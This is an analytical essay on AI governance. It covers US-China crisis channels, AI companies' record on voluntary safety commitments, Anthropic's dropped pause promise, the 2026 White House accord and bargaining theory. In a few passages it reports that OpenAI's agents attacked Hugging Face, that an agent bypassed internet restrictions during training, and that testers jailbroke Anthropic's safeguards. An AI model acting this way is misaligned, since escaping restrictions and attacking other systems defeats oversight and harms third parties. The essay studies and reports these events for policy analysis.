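*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for starting small. Officials who have already met know whom to call in an emergency and are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Regular meetings may also continue after goodwill between the two presidents fades. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level talks and crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But the 2024 Geneva dialogue didn't survive the next change of government in Washington.

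How much trust the channel can build depends on what each side has to do. Exchanging telephone numbers is weak evidence of good intentions, because a government that planned to exploit the other would do it just as readily. Promptly reporting embarrassing accidents would be better evidence, but it would mainly show that a government is candid about accidents. It would be weaker evidence that the government would hold back a powerful weapon.

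Critics worry that such channels let governments look responsible while they continue to race. A leader who can announce a hotline may feel less pressure to limit the systems that make it necessary. Su Lian Jye, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, called the dialogue a good start but doubted that it would settle disagreements about the pace of AI development, according to JawaPos' *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026). A channel could also do harm if it made governments bolder. Suppose there are two serious incidents a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of escalating into a military crisis. A channel that halves this chance cuts the expected number of crises from 0.2 to 0.1 a year. But if governments felt safer and took more risks, and the number of incidents rose to five, the expected number of crises would be 0.25 a year, higher than without the channel.

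There is little evidence that this has happened. Trump had ruled out slowing down before the two governments agreed on the channel, so it didn't replace any restraint on offer. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. If he is right, two countries that held out for a joint slowdown in 2026 would have got neither the slowdown nor the channel.

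The criticism may become stronger as demands for restraint grow. In November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and said it couldn't wait until 2027, VOA reported. It would be a poor answer for the administration to say that it is already managing the danger with China, because a channel for reporting accidents doesn't limit what either country builds.

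## Which promises have AI developers kept?

AI developers have made many safety promises since 2023, and several have come due. The companies have mostly kept their promises to publish something. Their record is worse or unknown on promises that required them to give up computing power, secrecy or time.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. The commitments were supposed to last until laws covered the same issues. Biden's executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but nobody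 has withdrawn the commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the best measurement of what followed. It uses the White House's own wording to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tested its models internally and whether it limited access to the model weights to staff who needed it. A company scored one point for each question if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The evidence runs to the end of 2024.

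OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Meta scored 66.7, Nvidia 50 and Apple, which had signed last, 13.3. The average was 54 per cent. Results also varied widely from one promise to another.

| What the companies promised | How many of the 16 published evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses their models are unsuitable for | 15 |
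| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk the commitments name | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, but companies also do this to advertise their models. They would probably have done it without promising the White House, so it is poor evidence that they would keep a promise that hurt them. The highest average for any commitment, 92.2 per cent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is also misleading, because half of the companies earned full marks by not making models that produced either.

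The worst results were for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, among them Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points. (A figure of 22.9 per cent also appears in the paper, but it doesn't fit the individual scores. Even if all five companies that scored anything had earned two points, the average would be only 20.8.)

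### Why isn't disclosure the same as conduct?

A company that scored zero on weight security may still have had excellent defences and kept quiet about them, partly to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft described some of their precautions, so the others could probably have published a little more without much risk.

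The scores can also be too generous. The researchers used only what companies published about themselves, not press reports, leaks or outside tests. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did other things that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

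Companies' disclosures can differ widely from their conduct, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose six of ten companies protect their weights well, but only two of the six publish evidence of it. One of the four careless companies publishes a reassuring description of defences it rarely uses. Three companies then earn the point, for a score of 30 per cent, although 60 per cent kept the promise. If all six careful companies published their evidence, the score would rise to 70 per cent, even though no company had changed how well it protected its weights.

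The vague wording of the commitments made scoring even harder. A promise to "protect children", for example, is hard to score if nobody has said what that would involve. Two researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 per cent. On yes-or-no questions where about half the answers are yes, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the initial judgements were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers discussed every disagreement before settling on a final score.

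Another gap in the July 2023 wording was that it covered only models more powerful overall than the existing industry frontier, so a company that kept releasing models slightly worse than GPT-4 would have had no obligations. In September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the same company's previous best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024.

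Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 for the other companies. The commitments suited companies that train large models for the public, and several of the later signatories did little of that, so the gap doesn't show that the early signatories were more honest. Wang and colleagues think the commitments were probably a better match for the early companies' existing business practices. If so, the promises may have changed the companies' behaviour less than the scores suggest.

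Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. To help answer this, Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, listing what they did to keep it and what they changed. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. But companies can be lenient when they judge themselves. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with rewarding people who found flaws, but the researchers gave it no point because it hadn't specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

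### The Seoul pledge

The 2024 pledge to write safety frameworks is easier to judge because it had a deadline. Sixteen companies made the pledge in Seoul that May and had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to fulfill it. They included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati developers as well as the large American ones.

Most of the original sixteen companies kept their promise. By March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks, including ten of the sixteen. Several had published in the week or so before the summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. Companies faced no penalty for missing it, but anyone could see which ones had missed it.

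One of the ten, xAI, was a doubtful case. On the day the summit opened, it published a document marked as a draft, which applied only to models it hadn't begun to develop. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline too, and published the final framework in August 2025. A strict scorer would count this as a broken Seoul pledge, while a lenient one would count it as a six-month delay. Either way, outsiders could follow the whole episode on xAI's website.

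The Seoul text also contained a much larger promise. Companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. The summit didn't test this promise. A company could publish an acceptable framework on time without giving outsiders any evidence that it would stop a profitable project.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

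In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to give the team, over the next four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. OpenAI appeared to be giving up something valuable, because computing power was scarce and its other researchers wanted to use it to build products.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune magazine then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and had never come close to providing 20 per cent.

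It is still hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The promise could mean 20 units over four years, an average of five a year, and OpenAI could have intended to provide most of them in the last year, which ends in July 2027. It could also count safety research by other teams towards the total. Only OpenAI knows how much computing power it had secured or who used it, so outsiders have to rely on what former employees say.

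The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would have later. If its supply tripled every year, 100 units would become 900 after two years, and a team receiving five units a year would then have about half of one per cent of the total. On the more generous reading, the team would receive 20 units every year, but its share would still fall to just over 2 per cent.

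On the available evidence, OpenAI probably didn't do what it had led people to expect. A better promise would have set an amount for each quarter and let an outsider inspect the records. OpenAI would then have had to deliver the first quarter's amount by the autumn of 2023, while the people who had asked for the promise were still there.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stronger safeguards for more capable models. If Anthropic's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, the company would pause training or hold back the model until the safeguards were strong enough.

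This was an if-then commitment, the kind Holden Karnofsky recommended to the whole industry in the Carnegie Endowment primer in 2024. He wanted developers to try such commitments voluntarily and find out which tests and safeguards worked. Governments could later turn the best of them into rules. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

Part of the promise fell due in May 2025. Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give people with basic technical training real help with chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required. This is a fairly good example of a developer keeping a deferred promise at some expense, though Anthropic met the standard partly by changing it. About a week before the release, it had narrowed the security requirement so that the safeguards no longer had to stop some insiders who already had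 access to systems that handled the model's weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause.

| | Before February 2026 | From 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards fall behind? | Anthropic pauses training or holds back the model | Anthropic delays only if it has a significant lead |
| What if a rival carries on regardless? | The pause applies, but since 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed the same danger line without them | Anthropic can carry on too |
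| What about safeguards that one company can't provide alone? | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| What does Anthropic publish? | Summaries of its tests and safeguards | Safety roadmaps and regular risk reports |

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It also said that governments had acted slowly, and that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The strongest security it had planned for might be impossible without a government's help.

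Karnofsky, who had advocated the change, thought the firm commitments had been a mistake and preferred ambitious public goals. He has a point. If a company has promised to stop unless it meets a fixed standard, its staff are under great pressure to decide that it has. They can be more candid if the worst consequence is an unflattering report. But a goal that a company can miss without changing what it does is a much weaker restraint on a company that wants to carry on.

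Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued that the change gave people good reason to rely less on Anthropic's new commitments, because the company had benefited from their belief in the earlier ones. Some people may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or argued against stricter laws, partly because they expected the company to stop if things became dangerous, and they can't easily undo those decisions now.

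Anthropic didn't break the rules of its own policy by rewriting it. From the first version, the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. That version also allowed much looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. A careful reader in 2023 could see that the company was promising to pause unless it changed the policy through the proper procedure.

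There is also no public evidence that a pause was due when Anthropic changed the policy. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it could be tested, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would have kept it. The reasons it gave concern its rivals, so this looks more like the ordinary commitment problem than a type shift. By 2026 Anthropic had already gained goodwill from the promise, and it stood to lose far more by pausing than it did when it made the promise.

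The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul, which made no exception for a company whose rivals were close behind. But no court or secretariat oversees those commitments, so nobody is responsible for deciding whether Anthropic is still complying.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months after Anthropic dropped its promise, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that they had paused some of their work. On 18 August, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

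OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. It said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident it had better safeguards. This wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, OpenAI could have kept training those models on tasks that didn't involve tools, although the press reported a halt to training.

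These pauses differ from the promise that Anthropic dropped because the companies mostly reported them after they had begun or finished. A company can't break its word about something it has already done, but it can describe it inaccurately, and outsiders have little means of checking. A data centre that stops one kind of training can use the same chips for another, so its electricity use might hardly change. Employees would know whether the work had stopped, and a cloud provider might be able to tell in part. Customers can see that a company hasn't released a model, but not whether its staff are using it or why it is late.

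It is also unclear how much the pauses reveal about the companies' motives. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and even a careless developer would then have had good reason to pause, if only to reassure its customers and lawyers. The pauses would be better evidence of caution if a company had stopped before an accident, or had stayed stopped while a rival overtook it. They do show that developers can interrupt training for a few weeks when they want to. That weakens the claim that a short pause is impossible, but it doesn't help much with the harder problem of a long one.

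### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could settle some of these questions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to take on such "embedded" evaluators in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

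This is potentially a much better commitment than a promise to pause. An evaluator with a desk, a login and permission to talk to staff could see whether a training run had stopped. A company would also find it hard to end the arrangement quietly, because the evaluators would notice. But outsiders need to hear from the evaluators themselves, not only from OpenAI. An evaluator would have to confirm that it had been admitted, say what the company had withheld, and be free to publish bad news without the company's approval.

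The companies have already allowed some similar access for a narrower purpose. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the Hugging Face attack and published its own report in August. That investigation was brief and covered a past event, whereas an embedded evaluator would have to be in place before anything went wrong. As of September, the companies had promised the wider access but not yet provided it. Outsiders can judge whether the companies have kept that promise by what the evaluators can report.

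### The September accord

The White House accord, signed later that month, would give outsiders a role in all six companies. Five of the six had also made the 2023 commitments. The exception is SpaceX, which signed the accord through its AI business, xAI.

According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company must have four layers of control. The company must monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team must have the power to make sure the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" must also assess the controls. An independent committee of the company's board must receive reports from everyone involved and see that problems are fixed.

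The auditors have to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it designs a weak alarm that goes off only when a model tries to break into a bank, an auditor could truthfully report that the alarm works as intended. The auditors report to the board committee, and the quoted text doesn't require anyone to publish their reports, but the signatories say the four layers will give the public confidence.

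The accord also leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but her criticism is sound. Desai (2026) explains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. It could also agree to leave the most serious risks out of its assessment, and customers might mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

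### What did the companies agree to on 3 December?

The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the White House's AI task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. How much it adds depends partly on the verbs used for each step, which vary.

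| Step | Due | Verb | What could an outsider check? | What is left open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | Whether the company names the people in charge | The team's size and powers |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | The auditor's name, if the company or the auditor gives it | Access, conflicts of interest and publication |
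| Announce a process for bringing in internal controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | Whether there is an announcement | When the controls will work |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" | The standards, if the company publishes them | How strict they are |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" | Whether the company says the committee met | What it found, and what happens if it doesn't meet |

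"Will aim to" is the weakest of these phrases and "committed to" is the strongest, and both are the White House's own words. In the Reuters report of the statement, "agreed to" is outside the quotation marks in the sentence about auditors, so it may be the reporter's paraphrase. The difference between "agreed" and "committed" probably matters little, since neither is enforceable. The difference between doing something and aiming to do it matters more, particularly because the board committee is the body that is supposed to make sure problems are fixed.

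The strongest wording applies to a step that outsiders may not be able to check. Each company has committed to minimum internal standards, but it sets those standards for its own controls and could satisfy the commitment with a short document that nobody outside ever sees. The wording on hiring an auditor is weaker, but that step is easier to confirm.

The December wording is also weaker than the September text in some places. In September the companies promised to have controls that ensured their models didn't hack other systems, but the first deadline requires them only to announce a process for introducing such controls. A company can therefore meet this deadline by publishing a plan for later work. This may be sensible, because good controls take longer than four weeks to build, but it means the near-term step is again a promise to act later.

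The description of the auditor's job also changed. The September text calls for independent assessments of whether the controls work. In the December statement, as CNA reported it, the auditor is to "monitor model safety", with no mention of "independent". The December wording may just be a shorter summary, since the September accord still applies. But "monitor" could imply continuous work inside the company, while an assessment might be a single visit, and the two would require very different access.

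By 31 January 2027 an outsider could find out whether each company had named an auditor, announced a process and reported a board meeting. Desai's article suggests better questions to ask the auditor: what it was allowed to examine, what it left out, whether it had worked for the company before, and whether it could publish an unfavourable finding. If a company refused to answer, that would be some evidence of carelessness, because a careful company would usually gain from answering. It wouldn't be proof, since some details could help hackers.

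The government may answer some of the open questions later. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how Washington should handle rapid AI development, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, which will cover "model control and accountability". The 120 days end around 12 February, almost two weeks after the companies' last deadline, so the companies will have chosen their auditors and written their minimum standards before the government has said what it thinks good ones look like.

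The accord now partly meets one of the recommendations that Wang and colleagues made after studying the 2023 commitments. They wanted precise promises, and a date for hiring an auditor is more precise than a promise to advance privacy. They also wanted promises suited to each company's business, but Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, signed the same text as Anthropic. Their third recommendation was a way for the public to verify what companies had done, which the December statement, as reported, doesn't provide.

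### Would a law do better?

The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Illinois has passed a law that will require outside audits of some AI developers from 2028. A developer covered by the law can't drop the duty by revising its own policy, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. It would have to persuade the legislature to change the law or a court to block it, and its opponents would have a chance to object.

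But a compulsory audit can also achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish annual bias audits of automated hiring tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. When Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers' websites for a 2024 study, they found audits on only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer could decide that its tool didn't have enough influence on hiring to count. To avoid this, an AI audit law needs to specify which models it covers and what the auditor may see, and require companies to publish at least the main findings.

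The Illinois duty also starts at least eleven months after the companies' last deadline under the accord. The six companies will probably have released several more generations of models by 2028, and until then their customers will depend on whichever auditors the companies choose this month.

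## When is a small commitment now worth more than a large promise later?

A government can compare a small step with a large promise by multiplying what each would achieve by the chance that it will achieve it. Suppose the government can get a developer to adopt a safety measure worth 10, on whatever scale it uses for danger removed, and is 90 per cent sure the developer will deliver. The measure's expected value is 9. Alternatively, the developer offers to withhold any model that becomes dangerously capable until safeguards are ready, a promise worth 100 if kept.

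The promise achieves nothing unless someone triggers it by honestly admitting that a model has become dangerous. The safeguards must also still be useful by then, which they won't be if thieves already have the model or a rival has released a similar one. If each condition has a 50 per cent chance of being met, the promise is worth at most 100 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25. For the promise to match the step's value of 9, the developer must have at least a 36 per cent chance of keeping its word, since 25 × 0.36 is 9.

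All these inputs are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them.

| Change to the example | Value of the promise if the developer is sure to keep it | Chance of keeping it needed to match the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 36% |
| The trigger is called honestly 90% of the time | 45 | 20% |
| The trigger is called honestly 20% of the time | 10 | 90% |
| An outdated promise does harm worth 20 instead of nothing | 20 | 45% |
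| The promise is worth 1,000 | 250 | 3.6% |
| The promise is worth 30 | 7.5 | No chance is high enough |

Larger promises usually demand larger sacrifices, so developers are less likely to keep them. Someone who thinks the promise could prevent a catastrophe will value it at 1,000 or more, and then almost any chance of its being kept seems good enough. But if the developer would have to give up its whole business to keep the promise, the chance could easily be below 3.6 per cent.

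The comparison also depends on what the government gives up in return. Suppose it makes a concession in advance for whichever commitment it accepts, perhaps by dropping a proposed rule, and the concession sets it back 5 for the step or 15 for the promise. The step then leaves it 4 ahead, and the promise matches that only if the developer has at least a 76 per cent chance of keeping it. A government that concedes nothing until the developer delivers avoids the risk of giving something up for a commitment that isn't kept.

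The government can often have both the early step and the later promise. It should then take the step too, unless doing so makes the developer so much less likely to make and keep the promise that the loss outweighs the gain. In the original example, the step is worth taking unless it lowers that chance by more than 36 percentage points. If the promise is worth 1,000, a fall of 3.6 points cancels the gain. People who disagree about early steps may therefore agree on how useful the steps are and disagree only about how much is at stake later.

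### Exchanging concessions in steps

Parties can also divide a large promise into small ones. Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Whoever pays second will be tempted not to, so neither wants to pay first. If they divide the money into a series of small contributions, each can "try the other's good faith for a small price" and stop as soon as the other does.

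Suppose two governments each have ten items to exchange, such as access to ten data centres. Each item leaves the giver 10 worse off and the receiver 15 better off, so a complete exchange leaves each side 50 better off. If they exchange everything at once, a side that defaults avoids a loss of 100, so each side will keep its word only if its later relationship with the other is worth at least 100 to it.

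If they exchange one item each per round, a side that defaults saves only 10. Defaulting in an early round also forfeits the gains from the remaining items, so the risk of default is highest in the last round, when a side has only the later relationship to lose. To prevent a default then, that relationship needs to be worth 10, a tenth as much as before.

If it is worth only 8, both sides will expect a default in the last round. Neither side then expects anything after the ninth round, so they default there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they exchange nothing.

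The governments could ease the last-step problem by exchanging less in each successive round. If they can divide the items as finely as they like, they could exchange about a third of the total in the first round and less than 1 per cent in the last. Each round would be small enough that the gains still to come would outweigh the temptation to default.

| How they exchange the ten items | Later relationship must be worth | Loss to an honest side if the other defaults at the start |
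|---|---|---|
| All at once | 100 | 100 |
| Ten equal rounds | 10 | 10 |
| Ten shrinking rounds | About 0.9 | About 34 |

Shrinking rounds suit parties that understand each other's incentives but have little future together. They are dangerous for a party that doesn't know what kind of partner it has, since it risks a third of everything on the first move. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the economist Joel Watson showed that partners who are unsure of each other in this way can begin with stakes low enough for even a pessimistic partner to accept, then raise them as the relationship survives. Small early steps help parties learn about each other, but they leave larger steps for the end, when small ones would help the parties finish. Parties that need to do both could start and finish with small rounds and make the middle ones large, but this takes longer.

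*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), by Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas, models two parties that can increase their cooperation but never reduce it. A party that has been cheated can't take back what it gave. It can punish the other only by refusing to go further, so it must always have something left to withhold. In the model, cooperation therefore has to grow gradually and, under fairly general assumptions, stops short of the best level no matter how patient the parties are.

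Some concessions can't be usefully divided into steps. The two reactors promised to North Korea would have produced no electricity when half built. A developer can admit outside evaluators to one training run and then to two, but pausing a tenth of a dangerous project may remove far less than a tenth of the danger. Dividing a concession also takes time, because each step has to be checked before the next. If each check takes three months, ten rounds take two and a half years, and by then the developers will be training quite different models.

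### Osgood's plan

Rivals can sometimes begin without any agreement. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in the Cold War should take a small peaceful step by itself and invite the other to respond. He called the plan Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. As Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* explains, the first side would announce each move in advance and make larger moves if the other side reciprocated. The moves would also vary in kind and become riskier only as far as the response justified.

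The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reported on a discussion of such moves with Tocsin, a Harvard student group. One idea was to make the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first. Another was to withdraw from some foreign bases. These signals are quite different, because sharing warning of an attack would make a surprise attack harder, while a country planning one might still willingly close a base it no longer needed.

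The usual example of GRIT is President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Moscow stopped jamming the Voice of America, and the two governments signed the partial test ban that August. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* describes mistrust as the main obstacle Kennedy was trying to overcome and reports that he knew Osgood's book.

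The episode is encouraging but provides limited evidence for GRIT. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and they had been negotiating over a test ban for years. The United States had also just finished a large series of atmospheric tests, so it gave up fairly little by pausing them.

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two governments removed thousands of weapons from service without spending years negotiating a treaty. But there were no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia hadn't done everything it had said it would.

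### The case for holding out

Parties may keep small commitments mostly because those commitments require little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states usually comply with treaties and concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. Downs and his colleagues replied that many treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's depth as how much it changes states' behaviour, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger penalties because the parties gain more by cheating.

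For example, suppose 100 developers sign a pledge to publish a safety policy and all of them do, but 90 would have published one anyway. Compliance is 100 per cent, and the pledge has changed the behaviour of ten companies. Now suppose the same developers sign a second pledge, to adopt an expensive safeguard that only five would have adopted otherwise, and 40 adopt it. Compliance is 40 per cent, but the pledge has changed the behaviour of 35 companies. A negotiator who judged the pledges by compliance would wrongly choose the first, which changed less behaviour.

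This objection is strong against treating an early step as proof of good faith, but weaker against taking the step, because a shallow agreement can become deeper. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Within three years, its members had agreed to eliminate them. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so its success is consistent with the view of Downs and his colleagues that deeper agreements need penalties of this kind. An AI agreement that starts small and never acquires penalties is less likely to deepen in the same way.

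An early, modest law can use up the political will for a stronger one. Legislators who have just passed a law on safety reports may feel that they don't need to return to AI for several years, and companies can cite that law when anyone proposes a stronger one. On the other hand, the first law may create officials, expertise and supporters that help a second one pass. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the first law sets a date for its review.

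Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that the prospect of a long relationship makes parties more likely to keep an agreement, but also gives them more reason to fight over its terms, because those terms will bind them for longer.

Suppose two countries are negotiating over AI inspections. The country that gets its preferred rules gains 1 a year, and each country loses 2 for every year without an agreement. If the agreement will last two years, the better rules are worth 2 in total, so neither country should be willing to hold out for more than a year. If it will last twenty years, they are worth 20, and a country might hold out for up to ten. Better verification can also make countries hold out longer, because terms are more worth fighting over when inspectors can enforce them.

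Fearon's argument counts against early steps that set lasting precedents, such as a definition of which models an agreement covers, and favours temporary steps. Two governments could try a set of inspection rules for a year and agree in writing that neither has accepted them permanently. They would have less reason to fight over the rules, but they would have to negotiate again before the year ended.

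### The 2026 dispute over if-then commitments

People working on AI safety argued about a version of this choice after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change on the day Anthropic announced it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many of them debate, replied in the comments that the whole strategy behind such promises had failed.

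Habryka argued that about three years earlier, advocates had a choice between two plans. They could tell governments that AI was already advancing too fast and ask for rules to slow it down immediately, or they could ask companies and governments for if-then commitments, which are agreements to slow down later if tests found dangerous capabilities. He estimated that about 60 per cent of the field's talent and money went into the second plan, including the organisations that design the tests. He wrote that "if-then commitments are dead", and in his view the plan had produced neither usable tests nor anyone willing to act on them.

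He wanted measures that would slow development gradually, such as making developers liable for harm, taxing chips and stopping construction of new data centres. He did not claim the world could have agreed on a sudden pause in 2023. He also thought advocates should have spent more time telling policymakers directly that AI could cause human extinction.

Karnofsky agreed that political will to slow AI down had been much weaker than he had hoped. But he thought this counted even more heavily against people who had asked for an immediate pause, since they had achieved nothing. He thought a global pause in 2023 would have been a mistake, because it would have kept researchers from studying more capable models while preventing almost no catastrophic risk. In his view, it would have been better to pause at the point where Anthropic's original policy implied a pause.

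Part of the disagreement is over which side the EU's rules support. Habryka cited the EU's AI Act as direct regulation, because it imposes duties on all frontier developers as soon as it takes effect. Karnofsky cited the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet those duties, as a success for policies like Anthropic's. They agree that no law requires developers to pause at a certain level of capability, and Karnofsky wrote that regulators hadn't come close to requiring this.

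The company policies have provided a model for laws about disclosure and planning. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's and describes the frameworks as a foundation for regulation, including in California. Supporters had predicted something similar. The earlier essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that a sufficiently competent state would regulate at once, but that company policies would make regulation easier by providing information about what developers already did. In 2026, Karnofsky added that legislators are far more willing to require what companies already do.

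They also disagree about what the promises did inside Anthropic. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making the company much better at preventing jailbreaks, in which people trick a model into giving forbidden help, in this case with chemical and biological weapons. He doubts that the many departments involved, which had other priorities, would have cooperated without a public goal. Habryka replied that anyone could jailbreak essentially any model with about ten hours of effort. But his example concerned a chemical weapon that Anthropic's safeguards weren't designed to cover. The testers said they had later found a way around the biological safeguards too. That took roughly 40 hours, and Anthropic fixed the flaw after they reported it. Habryka accepted that he might have been wrong.

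The largest factual question is whether direct regulation would have got further if more people had worked on it, and nobody can settle it. California provides a little evidence. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which Habryka cites as a proposal for direct liability, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law built around published safety frameworks. But SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature to become law, so a stronger campaign might have saved it, and the fight over it may have made SB 53 look moderate.

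Karnofsky and Habryka also differ in their values. Karnofsky wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain", because he thinks burdensome demands lead to box-ticking and a backlash against safety in general. Habryka judges a policy by how much it slows the growth of AI's capabilities, so he is much more willing to burden companies. This partly reflects different beliefs about the danger. Karnofsky thinks modest improvements reduce the risk by modest amounts. If they made almost no difference, the ratio of risk reduction to business pain would be a poor guide to policy.

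They also disagree about what a company owes people when it changes a promise. Karnofsky wants critics to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Habryka, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still face consequences for breaking its word. Habryka has the better argument. If a company loses nothing by revising a promise for good reasons, it will also lose nothing by revising one for reasons that merely sound good, and its public promises will no longer constrain it.

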